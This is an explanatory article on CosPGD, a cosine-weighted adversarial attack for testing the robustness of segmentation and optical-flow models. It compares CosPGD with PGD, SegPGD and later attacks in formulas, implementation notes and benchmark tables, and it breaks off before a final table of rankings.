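# CosPGD: a cosine-weighted adversarial attack for testing models that predict every pixel

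## Why plain PGD is a weak test for models that predict every pixel

CosPGD is an adversarial attack on computer-vision models that output a class or a value for every pixel. An adversarial attack searches for a change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the model's output wrong. Researchers use such attacks to test robustness, but if the search is poor, a fragile model can pass the test. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) proposed the method as a single tool for many kinds of model, including those that label objects in a street scene, estimate motion or sharpen a blurred photograph. CosPGD modifies projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers, by giving each pixel its own weight in the search.

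The CosPGD paper has appeared under two titles. Shashank Agnihotri and Margret Keuper, of the University of Siegen and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, posted the first version in February 2023 and called the attack "unified". Steffen Jung of the Max Planck Institute joined them for a revision. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2024) presented the conference version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, with affiliations at the University of Mannheim and the same institute, and changed "unified" to "efficient" in the title. The earlier version mostly stressed that one attack could serve every task, and the conference version adds that CosPGD spreads its errors over the whole image and needs fewer steps to do so.

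### Tasks, attacks and scores

Pixel-wise prediction includes both classification and regression tasks. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset common in this literature, has 20 object classes and a background class, and Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, has 19 classes. Optical flow is a regression task in which the model takes two consecutive video frames and outputs a vector for each pixel, giving how far the content at that pixel has moved across and down.

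CosPGD is a white-box attack, so the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, which measure how the error would change if each input value changed slightly. Few real attackers have that access, but testers normally do, and it makes the test harsher. The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change the input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε, which is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker may concentrate it in a few places. An untargeted attack pushes predictions away from the truth in any direction, while a targeted attack pulls them towards an output chosen beforehand, such as a flow field of zeros, in which nothing moves.

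The main score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels in the whole test set that the model correctly assigned to the class, divided by the number that belong to it in the ground truth or the prediction. mIoU is the average over classes. The class-averaged form of mean accuracy (mAcc) divides by only the pixels that truly belong to the class, so it does not count false alarms and is never lower than mIoU. Average pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that are right. If 90% of the pixels are road and a two-class model labels every pixel "road", its pixel accuracy is 90%, its class-averaged accuracy is 50% and its mIoU is 45%. Agnihotri and colleagues spell out mAcc as "mean pixel accuracy", so comparing mAcc across papers requires checking which formula each paper uses.

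For optical flow, the end-point error (epe) is the Euclidean distance between two flow vectors at a pixel, averaged over the image. An untargeted attack is stronger when the epe between the predicted flow and the true flow is higher, while a targeted attack is stronger when the epe between the predicted flow and the target is lower.

### What PGD does at each step

PGD owes its standing to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the form that the segmentation attacks use, it starts from the clean image plus random noise within the budget, and then repeats four operations:

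1. Run the model on the current image, compute the loss $L$ (the measure of error), and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
2. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry and move the colour value by a fixed step size α in that direction. In a targeted attack, where $L$ measures the distance to the target, move the opposite way.
3. Clip the total change so far to the range from −ε to +ε. (For an ℓ2 budget, project it back onto the ℓ2 ball.)
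4. Clip the resulting image to valid colour values, usually 0 to 1.

In symbols, with $X^t$ the image after $t$ steps, $f$ the model and $Y$ the correct output:

$$\tilde X = X^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{X^{t}} L(f(X^{t}), Y)$$

$$X^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(X^{\text{clean}} + \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}(\tilde X - X^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

With the common settings α = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), a colour value can reach the edge of the budget from its clean value in four steps, so most steps in a long attack revise whether each value goes up or down. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD, a variant of PGD that sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far, so the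 tester only has to set the number of steps.

There was good reason to trust PGD for image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions. But an image classifier makes one prediction per image, so raising the loss is the same as moving that prediction towards an error.

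A segmentation model gives one answer per pixel, easily 100,000 or more for one image. The obvious extension of PGD adds up the losses $L_i$ of all the pixels in an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and climbs the average:

$$L = \frac{1}{H \times W}\sum_{i=1}^{H \times W} L_i$$

Early robustness tests took this approach, including the one in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, which Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) described as the first rigorous evaluation of its kind. The problem is the objective that PGD optimises here, not PGD as an optimiser.

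### Why the summed loss misleads

The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the pixel's true class. This loss has no upper limit, so an attack can keep increasing it without flipping any new pixels. For example, if the attack has already flipped a pixel and $p_y$ is down to 0.01, lowering $p_y$ to 0.0001 raises that pixel's loss from 4.6 to 9.2 but doesn't change mIoU or accuracy.

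Whether it does so depends on the gradient, since the gradient decides the step. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, worked out how strongly a single pixel pulls. Let $u$ be the pixel's logits, the raw scores for the $K$ classes before the model turns them into probabilities. The derivative of cross-entropy is $p_y - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class $k$, and the squared length of this gradient obeys

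$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{CE}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

In the proof, the true class contributes $(1-p_y)^2$. The other probabilities sum to $1-p_y$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives the lower bound. It is at most $1-p_y$, because the square of a number between 0 and 1 never exceeds the number, and this gives the upper bound. Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls, so the pixels that are most wrong influence the attack most.

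If a single rival class holds all the remaining probability, the gradient's length is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. That is 0.014 for a correct pixel at $p_y$ = 0.99 and 1.40 for a wrong one at $p_y$ = 0.01, or 99 times as much. Suppose a model has 93 of every 100 pixels right at 0.99 and 7 wrong at 0.01. Those seven contribute about 88% of the summed gradient length before the attack has changed any prediction. PGD then keeps only the sign of the summed gradient for each colour value in the input. A colour value usually affects many output pixels, and when their contributions have opposite signs, the larger total sets the sign, however small the difference.

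The bounds concern only the logits, while the effect on the input also depends on how sensitive each logit is to each colour value. The gradient's length also cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, so a misclassified pixel's contribution does not grow without limit. But that contribution stays near full strength long after the pixel has flipped, while the confident correct pixels, which the attack still has to flip, contribute almost nothing. Croce and Hein had already described the weak gradient from confident correct predictions in classifiers, where the computed gradient can vanish entirely when the true class is close to certainty. APGD has the same problem because it uses the loss to measure progress, and summed cross-entropy can rise on already misclassified pixels alone.

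Direct evidence also comes from *SegPGD*, in which Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked a PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, that had been adversarially trained (trained on attacked images). They split the loss into the parts from correctly and wrongly classified pixels, and found that the wrongly classified pixels made up most of the total during the attack. They therefore measured convergence by the share of misclassified pixels instead of the loss. The diagnosis now seems settled, since *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same gradient bounds, and the dispute is over which weights should replace equal ones.

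A successful PGD attack is sound evidence that a model is weak, because anyone can check the harmful image, but an attack that fails after a few steps is very poor evidence that the model is robust. Plain PGD gets further with more steps, as the small pushes on correct pixels accumulate. Gu and colleagues saw the mIoU of one supposedly robust PSPNet drop from 28.5% after 10 steps to 10.5% after 100. Matyasko and colleagues blame the early PGD tests for a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. The problem persisted after those tests. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) re-tested well-known robust models with a wider set of attacks and found most of them far more sensitive than earlier reports had suggested.

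### SegPGD's repair, and where it stops

Gu and colleagues built SegPGD to correct the imbalance. At every step it sorts the pixels into those the model currently classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, and gives each pixel $i$ a weight $w_i$ that depends on its group:

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1-\lambda(t) & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is right} \\ \lambda(t) & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

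Here $t$ is the current step, counted from 1, and $T$ is the total number of steps. The rest of the procedure is the same as PGD. In a 20-step attack, correct pixels get a weight of 1 at the first step, 0.75 at the eleventh and 0.525 at the last, while wrong pixels get 0, 0.25 and 0.475. If λ reached 1/2, the two weights would be equal and the step would be the same as in plain PGD, because halving the whole loss doesn't change the signs of its gradient. Gu and colleagues also tried logarithmic and exponential schedules between the same endpoints, found that they worked about as well, and kept the linear one because it is simpler.

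If λ stayed at zero, the loss would ignore pixels that are already misclassified, and these pixels can become correct again when later steps change the same input values to flip other pixels. A fixed λ below 1/2 causes a milder form of this problem late in the attack, when most pixels are wrong and underweighted. SegPGD therefore focuses on the correct pixels first, then gradually raises λ to keep the flipped pixels wrong.

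Gu and colleagues make the importance of the rise in λ sound more certain than it is. Croce and colleagues later used a masked cross-entropy that drops wrong pixels from the loss, which in effect keeps λ at 0 throughout. With APGD and 300 steps, it was the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of their 18 settings. They acknowledge the danger of pixels flipping back, but conjecture that when the budget is large relative to the model's robustness, flipped pixels end up so far from the decision boundary that they rarely return, whereas with small budgets the balance between correct and wrong pixels matters more. This seems plausible and fits their results, but they offer it only as a hypothesis.

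Agnihotri and colleagues raise a different objection to SegPGD, that its pixel weights depend only on whether each pixel is correct and on a fixed schedule. A barely correct pixel gets the same weight as a correct one the model is sure of, and the weight jumps whenever a pixel switches between correct and incorrect, which can make the direction of the steps fluctuate. The schedule applies one λ to the whole image, regardless of how the attack is progressing, and by the end it has removed most of the weighting that distinguishes SegPGD from plain PGD. Because λ also depends on the total number of steps, $T$, the first 20 steps of a 100-step run are not a 20-step SegPGD attack, so a tester who wants scores at several lengths has to run each one separately.

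The rule doesn't work for regression, because a predicted flow vector is almost never exactly equal to the true one, so every pixel would count as wrong from the start. Flow benchmarks use error cut-offs for scoring, and Agnihotri and colleagues report an outlier rate on the driving dataset KITTI 2015 that uses cut-offs of 3 pixels and 5% of the true motion. But an attack steered by a 3-pixel cut-off would treat an error of 2.9 pixels the same as an error of 0.1 and differently from an error of 3.1, and the right cut-off would change with the dataset and the speed of the motion. CosPGD needs no cut-off because it weights each pixel's loss according to the cosine similarity between prediction and target, which varies continuously.

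## How CosPGD weights each pixel, and how to run it

CosPGD keeps PGD's steps and clipping and changes only the loss. For an untargeted ℓ∞ attack on a segmentation model, the algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise between −ε and +ε to the clean image, and clip the result to valid colour values.
2. Run the model on the current image to get the logits $u_i$ of each pixel $i$.
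3. Apply the softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, to get the class probabilities $p_i$.
4. Write the true class as a one-hot vector $e_{y_i}$, with 1 for the true class and 0 for all others, and compute its cosine similarity with $p_i$. This is the alignment weight $w_i$.
5. Multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by its weight and average over the image.
6. Take PGD's signed step of size α, using the gradient of this average.
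7. Clip as in PGD, and go back to operation 2 until all $T$ iterations are done.

In symbols, the untargeted loss is

$$L_{\cos} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i} w_i L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i \cdot e_{y_i}}{\|p_i\|_2\,\|e_{y_i}\|_2} = \frac{p_{i,y_i}}{\|p_i\|_2}.$$

Dividing by $\|p_i\|_2$ usually makes the weight larger than the true class's probability, because softmax outputs have a Euclidean length below 1 unless one class has all the probability. The weight also depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. Suppose a pixel's true class has probability 0.4. If one other class has the remaining 0.6, the pixel is misclassified and its weight is 0.55. If 20 other classes have 0.03 each, the pixel is classified correctly and its weight is 0.95, although the cross-entropy is the same in both cases. The weight lies between 0 and 1 because probabilities and one-hot labels have no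 negative entries. A misclassified pixel's weight is never more than about 0.71, because at least one other class is as probable as the true class.

CosPGD weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between the model's output and the true label. Matyasko and colleagues instead describe the weight as the similarity between the original and adversarial outputs. The two versions differ wherever the model's prediction on the original image is wrong or unsure, so anyone who re-implements the attack from a secondary description should check that the weight uses the true label.

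### Two pixels under three attacks

Suppose there are three classes and class 1 is correct. Pixel A predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and is right. Pixel B predicts (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and is already wrong. The cross-entropy gradient on the logits is the prediction minus the one-hot label, so it is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for A, with length 0.37, and (−0.95, 0.9, 0.05) for B, with length 1.31. The alignment weights are 0.95 for A and 0.06 for B. Multiplying each length by the pixel's weight shows how hard the pixel pulls on the attack, if the weights count as constants when the code computes the gradient:

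| Attack | Pull of pixel A (right) | Pull of pixel B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.37 | 1.31 |
| SegPGD, step 1 of 20 | 0.37 | 0 |
| SegPGD, step 20 of 20 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| CosPGD | 0.36 | 0.07 |

Under plain PGD, B has 3.5 times as much influence as A, even though B is already misclassified and attacking it further gains nothing. CosPGD gives A about 5 times as much influence as B, at whatever step the two pixels have these predictions. SegPGD ignores B at first, but from the tenth of 20 steps B has more influence than A.

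The same arithmetic shows a limit of CosPGD. When a single rival holds all the remaining probability, the weighted pull is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\;p_y(1-p_y)}{\sqrt{p_y^2+(1-p_y)^2}},$$

which is symmetric around $p_y = 0.5$ and largest there. A correct pixel at 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.01 both pull with 0.014, where plain PGD gives the wrong one 99 times as much. In an image with 93 such correct pixels for every 7 wrong ones, the wrong pixels' share of the summed gradient length drops from about 88% to 7%. But the confident correct pixel pulls no harder than it did under PGD. CosPGD removes the excess influence of lost pixels and concentrates on those near the decision boundary, and confident correct pixels gain only because the competition is weaker. Matyasko and colleagues treat the position of this peak as the thing to tune, and found that no fixed position is best for every model and budget.

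### Why a targeted attack uses one minus the cosine

With $Y^{\text{tgt}}$ as the chosen output, a targeted attack steps downhill on

$$L_{\cos}^{\text{tgt}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_i \big(1-\cos(p_i, e_{y_i^{\text{tgt}}})\big)\,L(f(X)_i, Y_i^{\text{tgt}}).$$

In a targeted attack, high similarity means that the attack has succeeded at a pixel. Without the "one minus", pixels already at the target would get the most weight, and those still far from it would get a weight close to zero.

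For segmentation, though, the targeted weight corrects much less than the untargeted one. Cross-entropy already has a small gradient at pixels that have reached the target and a large one at pixels far from it, which is what a targeted attacker wants. If class 1 is the target in the example above, plain PGD gives B, which hasn't reached the target, 3.5 times as much weight as A, and CosPGD raises this to about 70 times. We can't tell from the formula alone whether this would speed up the attack or leave pixels like A so little weight that they move away from the target again.

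### How much the smooth weight guarantees

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that the jumps in SegPGD's weight also slow its convergence. CosPGD's weight does change more smoothly. With two classes, when a pixel's true-class probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its weight drops from 1 to 0 in SegPGD's first step, but only from 0.72 to 0.69 in CosPGD. By the last of 20 steps, SegPGD's drop is only from 0.525 to 0.475, so CosPGD's advantage is mostly in the early steps.

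Proposition 4.1 in the conference paper supports the claim with a bound on changes in the weight. Such a bound is easy to see for one-hot labels. The softmax denominator cancels in the cosine, which leaves

$$w = \frac{e^{u_y}}{\sqrt{\sum_k e^{2u_k}}}, \qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial u_y} = w(1-w^2) \le \frac{2}{3\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.385.$$

If the true class's logit changes by 1 and the others stay put, the weight changes by at most 0.385.

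CosPGD changes each colour value by α times the sign of its gradient, which is summed over many pixels. The sign function jumps at zero, so if the summed gradient goes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the step goes from +α to −α. With α = 0.01, that is a difference of 0.02, or almost two thirds of a perturbation budget of 8/255. A smooth weight makes large swings in the sum less likely, but no bound on the weight can rule out these reversals, so stability has to be shown by measurement.

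Agnihotri and colleagues tracked how the image gradients changed between iterations when attacking DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network, on a subset of the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation images. The absolute change in gradient values was larger for PGD, grew during the attack for SegPGD and stayed steady for CosPGD. The gradient also changed direction less often under CosPGD than under the other two.

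The result on direction is more convincing than the one on absolute changes, which depend on the scale of the loss. CosPGD multiplies every pixel's loss by at most 1, which shrinks both the gradient and its changes. SegPGD's schedule gives growing weight to wrong pixels, which have the largest gradients, so some growth is expected. Signs do not depend on scale, and the ℓ∞ attack uses only signs. Still, the results come from one network on one dataset. A stuck attack would also produce few reversals, so stability is useful only if the final scores are lower as well.

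### Whether gradients flow through the weight

Each pixel's weight depends on the prediction, and therefore on the image, so the programmer must choose how to treat it when computing the gradient. The code can hold the weight constant, as in the table above, or differentiate the whole product of weight and loss. Agnihotri and colleagues call the scaling "fully differentiable", which suggests the second option, but their package's documentation does not specify which one.

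It could matter a great deal for untargeted attacks. What follows is a calculation, and nobody's experiment. With two classes, the product is

$$w \cdot L = \frac{-\,p_y \ln p_y}{\sqrt{p_y^2 + (1-p_y)^2}}.$$

The product equals 0.33 at $p_y = 0.7$ and 0.49 at 0.5, peaks at 0.51 near $p_y = 0.41$, and falls to 0.25 at $p_y = 0.1$. An attack that maximizes it pushes a pixel only just past the decision boundary, and pulls the pixel back if it goes further. This happens to pixel B. With a constant weight, the gradient on its true-class logit is −0.05, so the attack keeps lowering that logit slightly. With gradients through the weight, the gradient is +0.11, so the attack raises the logit and starts moving the pixel back toward the correct prediction.

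More classes make this worse. For a given $p_y$, the weight is largest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally, which also makes the product largest. With the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC, the product peaks at about 1.2, when the true class has a probability of 19% and every other class has 4%, so the pixel is still classified correctly. A real attack may never reach this maximum, since it controls the image's colours rather than the logits, and each colour value affects many pixels at once. But a tester writing the attack from scratch would do well to hold the weight constant (in PyTorch, by detaching it) and to report that choice with the scores. The conflict does not arise in a targeted attack, because the loss and the factor of one minus the cosine both fall as the pixel approaches its target.

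### Budget, step size and iterations

The usual starting point is a budget of ε = 8/255 with α = 0.01, on images scaled from 0 to 1. If the model's code expects colours from 0 to 255, or normalises them, the budget has to be converted to match.

The step size should shrink with the budget. A step of 0.01 is about ten times a budget of 0.25/255, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient would jump to one edge of the budget at every step and the attack could make no finer adjustment. Croce and colleagues ran a small grid search at 4/255 and 8/255 for their own comparison, and extrapolated to the other budgets. They used the same steps for CosPGD and SegPGD:

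| ε | α | α as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 0.0008 | 82% |
| 1/255 | 0.001 | 26% |
| 4/255 | 0.003 | 19% |
| 8/255 | 0.005 | 16% |
| 12/255 | 0.006 | 13% |

At 8/255, their step is half the usual 0.01. Matyasko and colleagues avoided choosing a step size by letting APGD set it for every attack they compared, including CosPGD. They also started each run with a larger budget, then reduced it to the real one. These additions can strengthen an attack considerably, so a CosPGD score means little unless the reader knows which optimiser produced it.

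Agnihotri and colleagues report segmentation results after 40 iterations on ordinary models and 100 on adversarially trained ones. Both later comparisons ran CosPGD for 300 iterations. Croce and colleagues tested a combined attack of their own and saw substantial gains between 50 and 300 iterations, but only about 0.1 points more at 500. Although this test did not measure CosPGD, it is a reason to distrust robustness claims based on 20 or 40 iterations.

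Many testers keep the best image found during a run instead of the last one. Croce and colleagues kept the one with the highest loss. With CosPGD, the weighted loss is unreliable for choosing the best image because it can fall when the attack succeeds. Pixel A has a weighted loss of 0.34 and pixel B one of 0.17, so a successful attack that turns a pixel like A into one like B halves that pixel's weighted loss. Ranking the images by their share of wrong pixels is safer. APGD is affected too, because it adjusts its step according to whether the loss has improved. For their masked loss, which has a similar problem, Croce and colleagues used the mask to compute the gradient but not to check progress. The same separation should suit CosPGD.

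For an ℓ2 budget, the weights stay the same and only the step and the projection change. A standard ℓ2 step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, so it uses the relative sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs. The values of ε are not comparable between the norms. On a 512 × 512 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 28, so an ℓ2 budget of 8/255 would be nearly 900 times tighter.

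### The cospgd package

Agnihotri and colleagues distribute the attack as a small Python package, which `pip install cospgd` installs. Version 0.1.3 is the one to use, since Agnihotri and colleagues withdrew 0.1.2 because of its description. The package has no single command that runs an attack. The tester writes the loop and calls these functions from it:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `init_linf`, `init_l2` | create the random start within the budget |
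| `cospgd_scale` | multiplies the pixel losses by the alignment weights |
| `segpgd_scale` | does the same with SegPGD's weights, for comparison |
| `step_inf`, `step_l2` | take one step and clip the result |
| `lp_normalize` | limits the noise to a given norm |

Several mistakes weaken the attack without producing an error message. The loss passed to `cospgd_scale` must have one value per pixel. PyTorch's cross-entropy returns the mean by default. Multiplying the same mean by every weight, with the weights held constant, only rescales the whole gradient, so its signs do not change and the attack is plain PGD. `one_hot` must be true for segmentation, which also requires the number of classes, and false for regression, where a softmax over the target values replaces the one-hot label. `targeted` must have the same value in the scaling function and the step functions. `orig_image` must be the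 clean image from before the random start, or the budget will be centred on the wrong point. Pixels without a true class, such as the unlabelled object outlines in PASCAL VOC, need a loss of zero.

Agnihotri and colleagues also link to a version built into mmsegmentation, an open-source collection of segmentation models, so users don't have to write the attack loop themselves. Some published CosPGD scores come from other code. Croce and colleagues found no released code when they ran their comparison, so they re-implemented the attack from the paper and from correspondence with its developers.

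Computing the weights adds almost no running time, because the softmax and the cosine need no additional pass through the model. Running time depends mainly on the number of iterations, so 300 iterations take about 7.5 times as long as 40. Unlike SegPGD's weights, CosPGD's do not depend on the planned number of iterations, so a tester using a fixed step size can record the scores at 20, 40 and 100 iterations from a single run.

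## Testing segmentation models: CosPGD against PGD, SegPGD and later attacks

On models without a defence, CosPGD clearly beats both of its predecessors. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked networks that had seen only clean images in training, on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set, with ε = 8/255 and α = 0.01. Without an attack, DeepLabV3 has an mIoU of 76.2% and PSPNet 76.8%. Under attack, the mIoU (in %) falls to:

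| Model | Attack | 3 iterations | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | PGD | 10.69 | 8.00 | 7.02 | 7.01 |
| DeepLabV3 | SegPGD | 6.76 | 4.86 | 3.84 | 2.15 |
| DeepLabV3 | CosPGD | 4.44 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| PSPNet | PGD | 13.79 | 7.59 | 5.44 | 3.72 |
| PSPNet | SegPGD | 9.19 | 4.70 | 2.72 | 0.83 |
| PSPNet | CosPGD | 7.03 | 2.15 | 0.41 | 0.0002 |

On DeepLabV3, PGD gains almost nothing after the tenth iteration. An adaptive step size doesn't fix this, since APGD with the same loss still leaves 5.14% after 100 iterations. CosPGD is more effective after 5 iterations than SegPGD is after 100. Some example images suggest this is because PGD and SegPGD turned most of the picture into a class already present in it, which left the region that really belonged to that class correct. CosPGD changed that region to a third class.

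Still, plain PGD is enough to show that undefended models like these fail, since it lowers a network's score from 76% to 7% within ten iterations. A better attack shortens the test and brings the score closer to zero, but it doesn't change the conclusion.

The pattern holds for the transformer network SegFormer on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. At 8/255, CosPGD reduced the mIoU to 0.00% in 10 iterations, while SegPGD left 0.05% after 100. The gap was larger at 2/255, where the mIoU after 100 iterations was 3.30% under PGD, 2.19% under SegPGD and 1.37% under CosPGD. With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 on DeepLabV3, the mIoUs under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD were fairly close after 3 iterations (41.8%, 37.5% and 36.2%) and further apart after 100 (19.8%, 14.8% and 11.0%).

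Agnihotri and colleagues also tested PSPNet on images crafted to attack DeepLabV3. After 20 iterations, PSPNet's mIoU was 4.58% with PGD's images, 1.77% with SegPGD's and 1.21% with CosPGD's. Both networks use a ResNet-50 backbone (the part that extracts image features), so these results are only weak evidence of how well the attacks transfer to a very different model.

### Does CosPGD rank models sooner?

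Agnihotri and colleagues also claim that CosPGD correctly ranks DeepLabV3 as more robust than PSPNet even after few iterations, while SegPGD gets the order wrong at 3 iterations and right from 5, but their own results contradict this. At 3 iterations, PSPNet has the higher mIoU under all three attacks. The order reverses at 5 iterations under PGD and SegPGD, but only at 10 under CosPGD. By mean accuracy, it also reverses at 5 under CosPGD, so at best CosPGD ties with the other two.

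The "correct" order doesn't mean much here either. After 100 iterations of CosPGD, DeepLabV3 leads by 0.005% to 0.0002%, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one network over the other.

### A budget that separates models

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark from Agnihotri's group, has the same problem. It covers 76 trained segmentation models on four datasets and measures reliability as the lowest mIoU a model gets under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, each run for 20 iterations. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, almost all the models fail completely, so the scores can't show which designs are better. Scores differ more under the ℓ2 attacks, where models that do well on clean images also tend to score higher.

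Another solution is to use a smaller ℓ∞ budget. Croce and colleagues used their strongest method to attack an undefended UPerNet segmentation network with a ConvNeXt backbone. Its mIoU fell from 77.2% to 36.9% at 0.25/255, 8.6% at 0.5/255 and 0.6% at 1/255. Comparisons of undefended models should therefore probably use budgets below 1/255, with 8/255 reserved for models claimed to be robust.

### The dispute over robust models

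The choice of attack can change the conclusion about a robust model, and the evidence on whether CosPGD or SegPGD is stronger on such models conflicted. Croce and colleagues compared the two in 18 settings (six models, three budgets each), giving each attack 300 iterations. SegPGD reduced pixel accuracy more in all 18 settings and mIoU more in 17, with a tie in the other. The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which they built from three losses of their own, was stronger than both.

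One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the one-hot label. Its gradient on the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{JS}}{\partial u_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y \ln\!\Big(\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}\Big)\,(p_k - \delta_{yk}),$$

where $\delta_{yk}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, so the rest acts as a pixel weight, much as in CosPGD. It is 0.35 for a correct pixel at $p_y$ = 0.99 and 0.02 for a wrong one at 0.01. This is a milder correction than CosPGD's. If a single rival class has all the remaining probability, the wrong pixel still pulls nearly seven times as hard as the correct one, where CosPGD makes them equal.

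The second loss, the masked cross-entropy, leaves out every misclassified pixel. The third, the balanced masked cross-entropy, also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training-set pixels in its true class. This loss is meant to lower mIoU. Because mIoU never exceeds the class-averaged accuracy, lowering that accuracy also lowers the upper bound on mIoU. The average counts rare and common classes equally, so the division gives more weight to pixels from rare classes.

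SEA runs each loss for 300 iterations with APGD, starting at twice the real budget and shrinking it in two stages. For pixel accuracy, it then keeps the worst result for each image. That doesn't work for mIoU, which pools pixels over the whole test set. SEA instead starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU, then goes through the images and swaps in another attack's result wherever that lowers the overall mIoU, until no swap lowers it further.

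The results differ most for one robust model, a UPerNet trained on PASCAL VOC with five-step PGD at 4/255. Croce and colleagues attacked it at 12/255 and measured an mIoU of 26.4% under CosPGD, 15.8% under SegPGD and 5.5% under SEA.

Their appendix shows that they computed CosPGD's weight with a sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, whereas the conference version uses the softmax. They attribute the sigmoid to the 2023 CosPGD paper and had consulted its developers, so the choice was not careless. But it matters a lot, because the sigmoid squashes each logit separately, without comparing the classes. Suppose a pixel has logits (5, 3, 1). If the first class is the true one, the pixel is correct, and its weight is 0.99 with the softmax and 0.64 with the sigmoid. If the second class is the true one, the pixel is wrong, and the weights are 0.13 and 0.61. The sigmoid version gives the two cases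 almost the same weight, which makes it nearly plain PGD.

Subtracting 5 from all three logits leaves the predictions and softmax weights unchanged but changes the sigmoid weights to 0.97 and 0.23. The strength of the sigmoid version therefore depends on the overall level of a model's logits, which is unrelated to robustness.

Agnihotri and colleagues reran the test on the same model, inside SEA's code and with APGD for every attack. At 12/255 the mIoU (in %) was:

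| Attack | 10 iterations | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD, softmax | 21.51 | 12.67 | 12.66 |
| CosPGD, sigmoid | 31.92 | 21.57 | 21.09 |
| SegPGD | 22.17 | 12.78 | 11.27 |

The rerun also shows that the sigmoid explains only part of the original gap. Croce and colleagues had used plain PGD steps for CosPGD and SegPGD, but APGD with the shrinking budget for their own losses. Switching to APGD lowered the sigmoid version of CosPGD from 26.4% to 21.1%, and replacing the sigmoid with softmax lowered it further to 12.7%. APGD also lowered SegPGD from 15.8% to 11.3%. About 5 of the 14 points seem to come from the optimiser and 8 from the sigmoid, though this split is rough because the two groups' runs may differ in other details.

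Croce and colleagues were still right on two points. With the softmax, CosPGD is slightly weaker than SegPGD on mIoU after 300 iterations at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, and stronger only at 16/255 (2.90% against 3.36%). SEA also remains far stronger at 12/255. SEA's extra iterations don't explain the gap, since the balanced masked loss alone reached 6.7% in 300 iterations.

Agnihotri and colleagues reply that white-box tests rarely run for more than 100 iterations, and that CosPGD does better at low counts. At 16/255 and 30 iterations, it is clearly stronger, leaving 18.3% of pixels correct compared with SegPGD's 28.3%. This is a good argument for using CosPGD to survey many models on a limited computing budget, but a poor one for relying on it to certify a single robust model, because the tester then wants the lowest score anyone can find.

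### The 2026 comparisons

Matyasko and colleagues removed the optimiser as a point of dispute by running six attacks with the same optimiser settings for 300 iterations, on seven models at three budgets each. At 12/255, their CosPGD left the disputed UPerNet with an mIoU of 12.6% and a pixel accuracy of 34.6%, almost exactly what Agnihotri and colleagues had found with the softmax, which should settle the factual part of the dispute.

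TsallisPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A low $q$ favours pixels the model still classifies correctly with confidence, while $q$ = 1 gives plain PGD. During the attack, $q$ rises from −2 to 1, which shifts the most influence from pixels near $p_y$ = 0.75 towards pixels the model already misclassifies.

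The average ranks over the 21 settings, where 1 would mean the strongest attack every time, were:

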